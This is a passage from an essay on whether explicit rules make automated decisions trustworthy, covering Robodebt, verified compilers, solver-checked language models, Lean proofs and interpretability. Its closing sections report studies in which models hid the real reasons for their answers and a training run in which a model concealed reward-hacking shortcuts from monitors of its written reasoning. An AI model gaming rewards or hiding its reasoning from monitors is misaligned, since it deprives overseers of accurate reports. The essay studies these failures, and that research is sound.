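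The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had checked 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%. If the remaining cases turned out the same way, roughly two thirds of all the fraud findings were unsound. That is terrible, but it is lower than the 93% often quoted for the whole system. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) states that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but that is the agency's figure for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including those whose fraud findings it confirmed.

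A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the staff-assisted cases that the agency reversed, the original finding relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency dropped these cases unless the employer could supply week-by-week wages, which many employers were reluctant to do. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence that could show it.

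These reversals also suggest that adding people to the process is not enough. Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. But when staff accept an average as proof of weekly earnings, they repeat the program's mistake. Changing the evidence helped. After August 2015, trained staff made all fraud decisions and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

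The harm lasted much longer. Carr describes people who lost their homes, had their wages seized or went bankrupt. When lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce any. The logic tree recorded how the program had reached its finding, but it didn't prove that the claimant had done anything wrong.

### What a proof covers

Robodebt also had ordinary software faults, such as sometimes deleting details of income that people had already declared. Formal verification can rule out this kind of fault if the program's specification forbids it. Two studies of verified software show how much verification achieves and where errors remain.

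Compilers translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built a tool that generates random programs, translated each program with several compilers, and compared the results. If two versions of the same program computed different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

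One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers tested it for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in the verified parts. The other compilers all had errors in the corresponding parts. This is some of the strongest evidence that proofs make software more reliable.

The errors found in CompCert were either in code that the proof did not cover or in an assumption behind the proof. Some were in an early stage of translation that had not yet been verified. Another came from the proof's description of the processor, which omitted the size limit for a number inside one kind of instruction. The proof was still valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could produce a number too large to fit in the real instruction. CompCert's main developer later extended the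 verified part to cover some of the steps that had gone wrong.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Distributed systems run on several computers that must agree on shared data even when messages get lost or a machine fails. The researchers found 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the system to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the connecting code did not filter out duplicate messages, although the proof depended on each message arriving only once.

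Verifying Robodebt's program against its own business rules could have stopped it from deleting income records, but the program would still have divided A$26,000 by 26. Verifying it against the law would have been more useful, because the law requires the income of each fortnight. Anyone writing that requirement as a specification would have found that the tax data did not contain fortnightly income. A proof therefore protects people only if someone first states the right requirement. A language model that translates a question into logic can also fail at this step.

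### Reading, contesting and changing a rule

Defenders of explicit rules can reply that when a rule is wrong, people can at least read it, contest it and change it in one place.

In late 2014, before Robodebt had raised any debts, government lawyers read the proposal and warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. They could see this from the rule itself, without test data. With a neural black box, they would have had to wait for its outputs and look for a pattern in them.

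The warning did not stop the scheme. Readable rules cannot protect people when officials withhold them from those who have to approve them. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

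The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the business rules in 2017. He concluded that they accurately reflected the law and that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. By then, the department responsible for social security policy had given him a false account of its earlier legal advice. Ministers used his report to defend the scheme for two more years. In this case, readable rules made the scheme look more trustworthy than it was.

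The people who received the debts had no such access, because their notices did not explain the calculation. Amato still worked it out, and told the Royal Commission it was "really obvious" that the department had averaged her income over the whole year. Someone who knows her own circumstances can spot the kind of error a simple formula makes. She would have found it much harder to spot an error in a neural network's risk score.

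Contesting the rule was slow even for people who understood it. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. When one woman went to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the formula. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

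The rule was easy to change once the government had decided to do it. In November 2019, five years after the lawyers' first warning, a minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Michigan also switched off automatic fraud decisions. XCON was harder to fix because its rules depended on one another, while averaging was a single step that officials could remove. But someone can switch off a black box just as quickly, so being able to remove a single rule is an advantage only when the rest of the system has to keep running.

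Explicit rules had a clearer advantage in correcting the errors. The Australian government could identify the debts that relied on averaging, so it did not have to prove each one wrong separately. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion in debts. With an opaque model, it would first have had to work out which decisions the fault had affected.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to appeal and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Services Australia, the department's successor, reports that the government has accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than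 they remove the structural causes of such schemes. Publishing the rules would have let outsiders check them against the law in 2015, as the government's own lawyers had in 2014, without relying on officials to pass on the answer.

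## Language models whose answers are checked by solvers and proof checkers

A language model that works with a solver may write new formulas for every question, and often nobody reads them. Robodebt's averaging rule, by contrast, was written once by officials and read by lawyers before anyone used it. How much the lack of review matters depends on whether the model only searches for the answer or also translates the question into formal terms.

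### From English to logic to an answer

Logic-LM and LINC, two 2023 systems, work similarly. Suppose a user types: "Every car facing a red light must stop. Car 12 faces a red light. Must car 12 stop?"

1. The language model rewrites each sentence as a formula. The first becomes ∀x (FacesRed(x) → MustStop(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". The second becomes FacesRed(12).
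2. It writes the question as a formula too: MustStop(12).
3. A solver tests whether that formula follows from the others. It does, because the first formula holds for every x, including 12.
4. The system answers "yes". It would answer "no" if the opposite followed and "unknown" if neither did.

Both systems are designed to catch bad translations. Logic-LM returns the solver's error messages to the language model, which then revises its formulas. This fixes errors such as a missing bracket, but a well-formed formula can still mean something different from the original sentence. LINC samples several translations from the model and takes the most common result, which helps unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

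Belle and Marcus consider such pipelines an effective remedy for the false statements that language models make up, particularly in mathematical tasks and puzzles. The benefit depends on how the puzzles are worded. With LINC, GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher than it did reasoning in words on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in simple artificial English. The two methods did about equally well on FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural. ProofWriter's sentences are easy to translate into logic, so the solver's flawless deduction helps more there. Newer models are much better at deduction than GPT-4, so a solver probably adds less on such puzzles today.

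### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose that under the traffic code, a car may go only if the light is green. The correct formula is MayGo → Green, which means that if the car may go, the light is green. A careless translation reverses the arrow and gives Green → MayGo.

The light turns green while a pedestrian is still on the crossing. The solver can't conclude from the correct formula whether the car may go, but it derives MayGo from the reversed one in a single valid step. Checking the proof won't reveal the error, because the error is in the premise. A person has to compare the formula with the sentence in the code to find it.

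Other rules sometimes expose the error. If the code also forbids a car to go while a pedestrian is on the crossing, the reversed formula leads to the contradiction that the car may go and may not go. A system that checks for contradictions can then stop. But if nobody has entered the fact that a pedestrian is there, the formulas are consistent and the system permits the car to go.

In *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, Farrugia and Dingli (2026) measured the quality of such translations. They tested LogicLLaMA, a small language model that other researchers had trained for this task, and scored its formulas against reference versions, where 1 meant that all were logically equivalent. It scored 0.85 on 254 examples from FOLIO and 0.80 on 50 medical claims, but only 0.48 on the subset about drug interactions. Those sentences relate several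 things at once, which leaves more room for error. The best current models are far larger and should do better, but a hospital would need to test them on the kinds of sentences it uses, since the average for medical claims did not reflect the poor result for drug interactions.

Farrugia and Dingli also describe NL2Logic, a 2026 system that reached 99% syntactic accuracy, meaning a solver could read almost all its formulas. The reversed traffic rule would count as a success on that measure.

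### Any route to the answer, then a check

In the second arrangement, the model can look for an answer by any method, and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects the result. This helps because an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but a calculator can immediately confirm 89 × 97, whether that answer came from a method or a lucky guess.

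For mathematical theorems, the most widely used checker in AI work is Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. The model searches for a proof, using guesses, failed attempts, other AI agents or anything else.
3. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, goes through the result and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps.
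4. A further tool, such as the comparator that Lean's developers provide, confirms that the finished theorem is the one from step 1 and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

Using a proof checker to verify a model's answers changes the argument for trusting rules. The binding premise holds strictly, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step. People need to inspect only the statement being proved, which may be a single line, so the model's reasoning can be a complete black box. Errors are also easier to fix, because the checker identifies the step that failed and the model can try again.

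People have good grounds for relying on a theorem that a proof checker has verified, but those grounds come from the checker and the formal statement, so they do not extend to the model's next answer if nobody checks it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that OpenAI has since had to retract three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Three retractions are too few to compare error rates, but a wrong sign is the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

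### What the proofs of 2026 exposed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question revealed a gap that took him a year to repair. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities.

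Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes extracts from the agents' reasoning, which contain plenty of errors. The agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before working on it, and they found several that were false. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, another agent's objection led one agent to recheck a statement it had approved. The agent found that the statement was false and that it had cancelled a function on the wrong side of an equation. A mistake like that might go unnoticed for years in a prose proof, but in Lean it mainly wastes time, because a false statement cannot be proved unless the axioms or the checker are faulty.

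After the run, the team rebuilt the whole proof outside the platform the agents had used. The comparator confirmed that the proved statement matched the intended one and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted every part.

The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed. This could not weaken the final result, because its statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. To know what the agents proved, a reader therefore has to understand only one line out of 13 million.

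This matters because the proof is close to unreadable. Its 60,474 files have no comments, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 of them. The proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. By Claude's own count, which Anthropic published, an update of Lean and Mathlib changed about a quarter of the proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. But a proof broken by an update fails the check, whereas conflicts between XCON's rules could go unnoticed.

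The second case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the theorem in Lean in 24 days.

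The agents could not translate everything as written. Most of the problems in the published work were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, on the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that their proof takes a different route around the faulty argument. These errors had remained in work on which a whole field relied, so the project shows that a proof checker can find mistakes that careful human experts miss.

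The third theorem, VP ≠ VNP, was new. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas have more terms for larger tables, but they still differ only in their signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains.

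In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP that Claude had found. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes the release, which consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, also with a formal version. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

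No mathematician had read Claude's proof from beginning to end when Anthropic released it. If a human had written a proof of a famous conjecture, people would have had to wait months for experts to check it. But anyone with a suitable computer could run the proof checker on Claude's proof on the first day, so experts could concentrate on whether the formal statement matched Valiant's conjecture.

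### When the formal statement is wrong

Getting the statement right can be harder than it looks. In his Xena post, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. This statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it will not accept any proof of it.

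An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, such as 20 = 7 + 13. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it for even numbers from 6 upwards. The formal version in effect requires two primes p and q for which (p + q) − n is 0, which in ordinary arithmetic means that they add up to the target n. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for 20 and every other target. The proof passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran. He then tested 999,998 targets with ordinary arithmetic, and the pair was right only for 6.

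The two examples show which errors a checker can help to find. When a mistake makes the statement false, the search for a proof fails and someone will probably look for the reason, but when a mistake makes the statement true and easy to prove, nobody has a reason to look because the proof succeeds.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is long, which exposes it to the second kind of error. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. AI agents wrote the library that contains these definitions, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the exceptional groups carefully. He regards the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against omissions, because if a faulty definition described the wrong group,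 the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

Buzzard found that about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily conclude that the check covered the main result.

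Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the proof in the paper may still be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up does not correspond to the written proof. Anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on its methods therefore can't rely on the Lean check to show that the argument is correct. The mismatch is not in itself a reason to doubt the theorem, since Lean can verify a correctly stated theorem through a different proof.

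Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. Their result covers all possible texts, so it does not measure how often a good translator fails on ordinary ones, but it does rule out a program that could certify every translation as faithful. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one will therefore still require some judgment.

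### Errors in the checker

If we trust a model's proofs because a checker accepts them, the checker has to withstand models that are very good at finding bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was bogus. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which allowed a proof of a false statement. He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the comparator had offered no protection against the bug.

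The bogus proof also passed nanoda, a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on proof assistants, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knows of no case in which one found an error that the first had missed, and he compares them to a spare car that is towed on a trailer and breaks down along with the car in front. De Moura replies that the proof had to exploit unrelated bugs in Lean and nanoda, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Two checkers are therefore considerably safer than one, provided that people keep both current.

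Other bogus proofs are easier to spot. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents one that is a few lines long. It uses a function for cutting up text that should have returned an empty string by its logical definition, but returned the whole text when the computer ran it. If both results count as true, an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. But the proof needs an extra axiom, which says in effect that the compiler can be trusted, and a command that lists a proof's axioms will show it.

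*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean has shipped with it since October 2026. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure, but it does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore made a second version in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and the proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, which is much the same assumption mathematicians make.

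*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who created con-leche, adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. For now, then, a misstated theorem looks like a greater practical danger than an agent exploiting such a bug.

### Checking answers against a written policy

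Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which went on general sale in 2025, test a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A customer uploads a document, such as the company's rules on parental leave, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules that the customer can read, test and correct. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, language models translate the question and answer into those variables more than once. If the translations disagree too much, the service reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it or depends on facts that the employee has not supplied.

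As with a Lean proof, the chatbot can reach its answer in any way. But a person settles a theorem's statement once, while the service has to translate every new answer from English, so people again have to trust the translation.

Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. The corresponding figure in its researchers' own evaluation measures soundness, meaning that the checks rarely approve an answer that does not follow from the rules. False approvals are the more important error to avoid, but the figure doesn't measure how many correct answers go unapproved. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. A checker that approves 300 of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones has a false-approval rate of only 1%, yet it fails to confirm two thirds of the correct answers. The figure also doesn't measure whether the formal rules themselves are right. If the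 customer overlooks a reversed "only if" in them, the checks will consistently confirm wrong answers.

Farrugia and Dingli's own system shows how often a cautious checker may return no verdict. It compares medical claims with a small database of 98 facts about drugs. Of 50 claims, it confirmed 30, rejected one and left 19 undecided. They consider leaving claims undecided a safety feature, and it may well be one in a hospital, but a person still has to check those 19 claims.

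A language model can also follow a policy without a solver, by reading it along with the question. In τ-bench, an influential test of this from 2024, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy and simulated customers. GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and when each shop task was repeated eight times, it succeeded every time on less than a quarter of them. Those scores are out of date, but repeating each task is still a good idea, because a model that follows the policy in 95% of conversations will get eight in a row right only 66% of the time if its errors are independent.

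Which approach works better for a given policy depends on where the errors come from. If eligibility for a benefit depends on twenty conditions with exceptions to the exceptions, a model may lose track of one, but a solver will not. If the rules are few but loosely worded, most mistakes will be errors of interpretation, which a solver cannot correct. LINC's two results with GPT-4 follow this pattern, with a large gain on artificial sentences and almost none on natural ones.

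### Goals that nobody can write as rules

A leave policy might grant time off when a close relative is seriously ill. A solver can apply this rule once someone has decided whether the illness is serious, but that decision is usually the difficult part. If a language model makes it while translating the employee's message for the solver, the resulting proof assumes the decision is correct and doesn't check it. The same problem arises with "reasonable delay" in a contract or "excessive force" in a police manual.

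For other goals, there is little to formalise. A reply to an employee whose father has just died can state every leave rule correctly and still be cruel. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. A checker can usefully confirm that the reply gives the right number of days of leave, but it does not assess the rest of the reply.

Mathematics is well suited to proof checkers because a theorem's statement defines exactly what counts as success, and connecting the formulas to what they describe doesn't require measurements from a camera or questionnaire. But people also read proofs to learn why a theorem holds and to find methods they can use elsewhere. Anthropic expects mathematicians will soon publish a formal proof alongside most written ones, but it does not think the formal version should replace an explanation people can understand.

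## Whether the explanation shows the real reasons, and what readers do with it

People can rely on a computer-checked theorem without reading its proof, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice needs reasons that are short enough to read and that the program actually used. Advocates of explicit rules expect their systems to provide such reasons, because the steps that lead to an answer are already in a form people understand.

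### What a rule trace records

Suppose the car at the crossing stops, and its log lists the concept "red light", the rule about red lights and pedestrians, and the decision to stop. If the inference layer applied that rule to that concept, the log faithfully records this part of the computation, and nobody has to work out the reason afterwards.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) call such a system a glass box in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, because an auditor can reconstruct which rules contributed to a decision. They contrast it with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a black box's prediction by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. The simpler model only approximates the black box, so its reasons may not be the ones that produced the prediction.

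This is a real advantage, but "glass box" overstates it, because the log doesn't show how the network got from the pixels to "red light".

An accurate log can also mislead. If a red light and a pedestrian are both present, either is enough to make the car stop. A reader who sees only "red light" in the log will wrongly conclude that the car would have driven on at green. To prevent this, the log would have to list every sufficient reason or the changes that would have altered the decision.

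Some designs don't produce a trace. A network trained with the Semantic Loss normally runs without the rules used to train it, so if engineers display a rule beside its output, they are describing what they hope the network learned. That is an explanation after the fact, like those from LIME and SHAP. An auditor has to check whether the system executes the rule it displays.

### Reasons that the rules leave out

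An explanation can be incomplete even when no neural network is involved, as MYCIN, an antibiotic program from the 1970s, shows. Its users could ask WHY whenever it requested information. In one sample consultation, it asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user asks WHY, MYCIN answers that this helps determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY leads to whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and a third to a rule linking those drugs to infection with bacteria such as *E. coli*. Each answer correctly identifies the program's goal and the rule it was trying to apply.

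William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, tried to teach medical students with the program's explanations and was surprised by how little the explanations could accomplish. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's rules mention neither fact, so the program could apply the rule but not justify it.

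The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, a doctor who knew that the rule against it exists because it discolours teeth would prescribe it. Someone who knew only the rule couldn't judge whether to make an exception, because they wouldn't know whether the drug discolours teeth or stops the heart.

Clancey found other gaps. MYCIN often considered one hypothesis before another just because someone had entered its rule first. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but that assumption wasn't stated anywhere in the program. The numbers were ambiguous too. The corticosteroid rule gives *E. coli* a value of 0.4, which looks like a probability, but values in rules of this kind generally also reflected how important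 it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing the treatment.

Adding the reasons is hard. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, so someone has to decide where to stop. Physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. An explanation can also be satisfying without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it remained a useful memory aid.

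Clancey's solution was to relate each rule to a general account of how infections develop. A program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in those terms. For the rule about alcoholism, its explanation was that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and can breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat. The reader still had to know how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain.

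A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) now describes a justification as a design rationale rather than objective proof that a rule is correct. The rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. He also argues that whether a system is a glass box depends on the practices of the people around it. If he could start again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it fails. Predicting where the rules fail takes a much better understanding of them than repeating a trace does.

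### The asthma pattern

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s US project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a method that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

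Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers could not tell what else the neural networks had learned, so they judged the networks too risky and chose a simpler, less accurate model.

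Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up separate contributions from the patient's characteristics:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

- p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds.
- β is a starting value that is the same for everyone.
- f_i is the contribution of one characteristic x_i, such as age. Doctors can look at it as a graph.
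- f_ij is the joint contribution of two characteristics. The model uses only a limited number of these pairs.

Suppose the asthma term is −0.3, and a patient without asthma has a 10% risk. The odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. For a similar patient with asthma, the term multiplies them by e^−0.3, or about 0.74, which lowers the predicted risk to about 7.6%. A doctor who sees this term can delete it or redraw its graph without retraining the model, although related characteristics may still produce some of the effect.

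The model had a 0.858 chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random one who survived, on records of about 14,000 patients. A random forest, a standard black-box method, reached 0.846. The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time the doctors could see it.

This is strong evidence for legibility because more testing on the same kind of data would not have revealed the danger. The test patients came from hospitals that gave asthma patients extra care, so a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk scored well.

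The case supports readable models in general more than it supports domain rules. The computer learned the asthma rule from data, and doctors used their own medical knowledge to recognize the problem. The inputs were also easy to interpret because the records already listed asthma, whereas a neuro-symbolic car has to find its concepts in an image. An engineer could also have probed the black box by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and watching the neural network's prediction. But the engineer would have had to suspect asthma first, while a doctor reading the graphs could notice a pattern that nobody was looking for.

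### How large a model can a person read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader who has only the explanation can't tell which cases those are.

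She also rejected the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules was about as accurate in one Florida county. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check in seconds whether a rule applies to him. He can also object that the list treats him differently because he is a man, which would be hard to do with a tool whose formula is secret.

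Zachary Lipton questioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) whether some types of model are inherently readable. He separated several meanings of "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has a meaning people can understand. A system with thousands of rules may be decomposable but is not simulatable. Lipton concluded that a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. XCON illustrates his point, because DEC's engineers could read any of its 6,200 rules but struggled to predict what a new one would do.

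Rudin and Lipton disagree less than it may appear. She recommends models small enough to read, and he objects to calling a model readable just because it consists of rules. Neither argument favours a neuro-symbolic system as a whole, because its concept extractor can contain millions of parameters even if its rules fit on one page.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb saw the advantage of rules in the trace for a single decision, which is usually short enough to check. But to predict what the system will do with the next patient, a reader also needs to know which rules did not apply this time and when they would.

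In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues tested how the size of a rule set affects readers. They asked people to work out a rule set's output, check a given output, or decide whether a change to the input would alter it. People took longer with larger rule sets, and new intermediate concepts slowed them most, while accuracy changed much less. The rule sets were tiny compared with XCON's, but the result suggests that size will affect hurried readers first, and that the intermediate concepts Clancey wanted to add would also slow readers down.

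### Reasons that a language model writes down

Language models that reason in words seem to offer a readable trace without any formal rules. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next word. But other things can influence the answer without appearing in the text.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written explanation can omit the real reason for its answer. They gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. On new questions the models then favoured A, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

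In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still sound because the researchers supplied the cause of the changed answer and therefore knew what a faithful explanation had to include.

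Another concern is that newer models can leave more out of their written reasoning if they rely on it less to solve problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same update, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

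Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. (Shortcuts here are ways to score well without doing the task properly, not the wrong groundings of concepts discussed earlier.) Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that looked only for admissions would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

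A rule trace makes it easier to find where an influence entered. If the inference layer receives only the listed concepts, a professor's remark can influence the decision only by changing one of them. An auditor may still not know why a concept changed, but can limit the search to the concepts, whereas with written reasoning the influence could have entered anywhere.

### Reading the network directly

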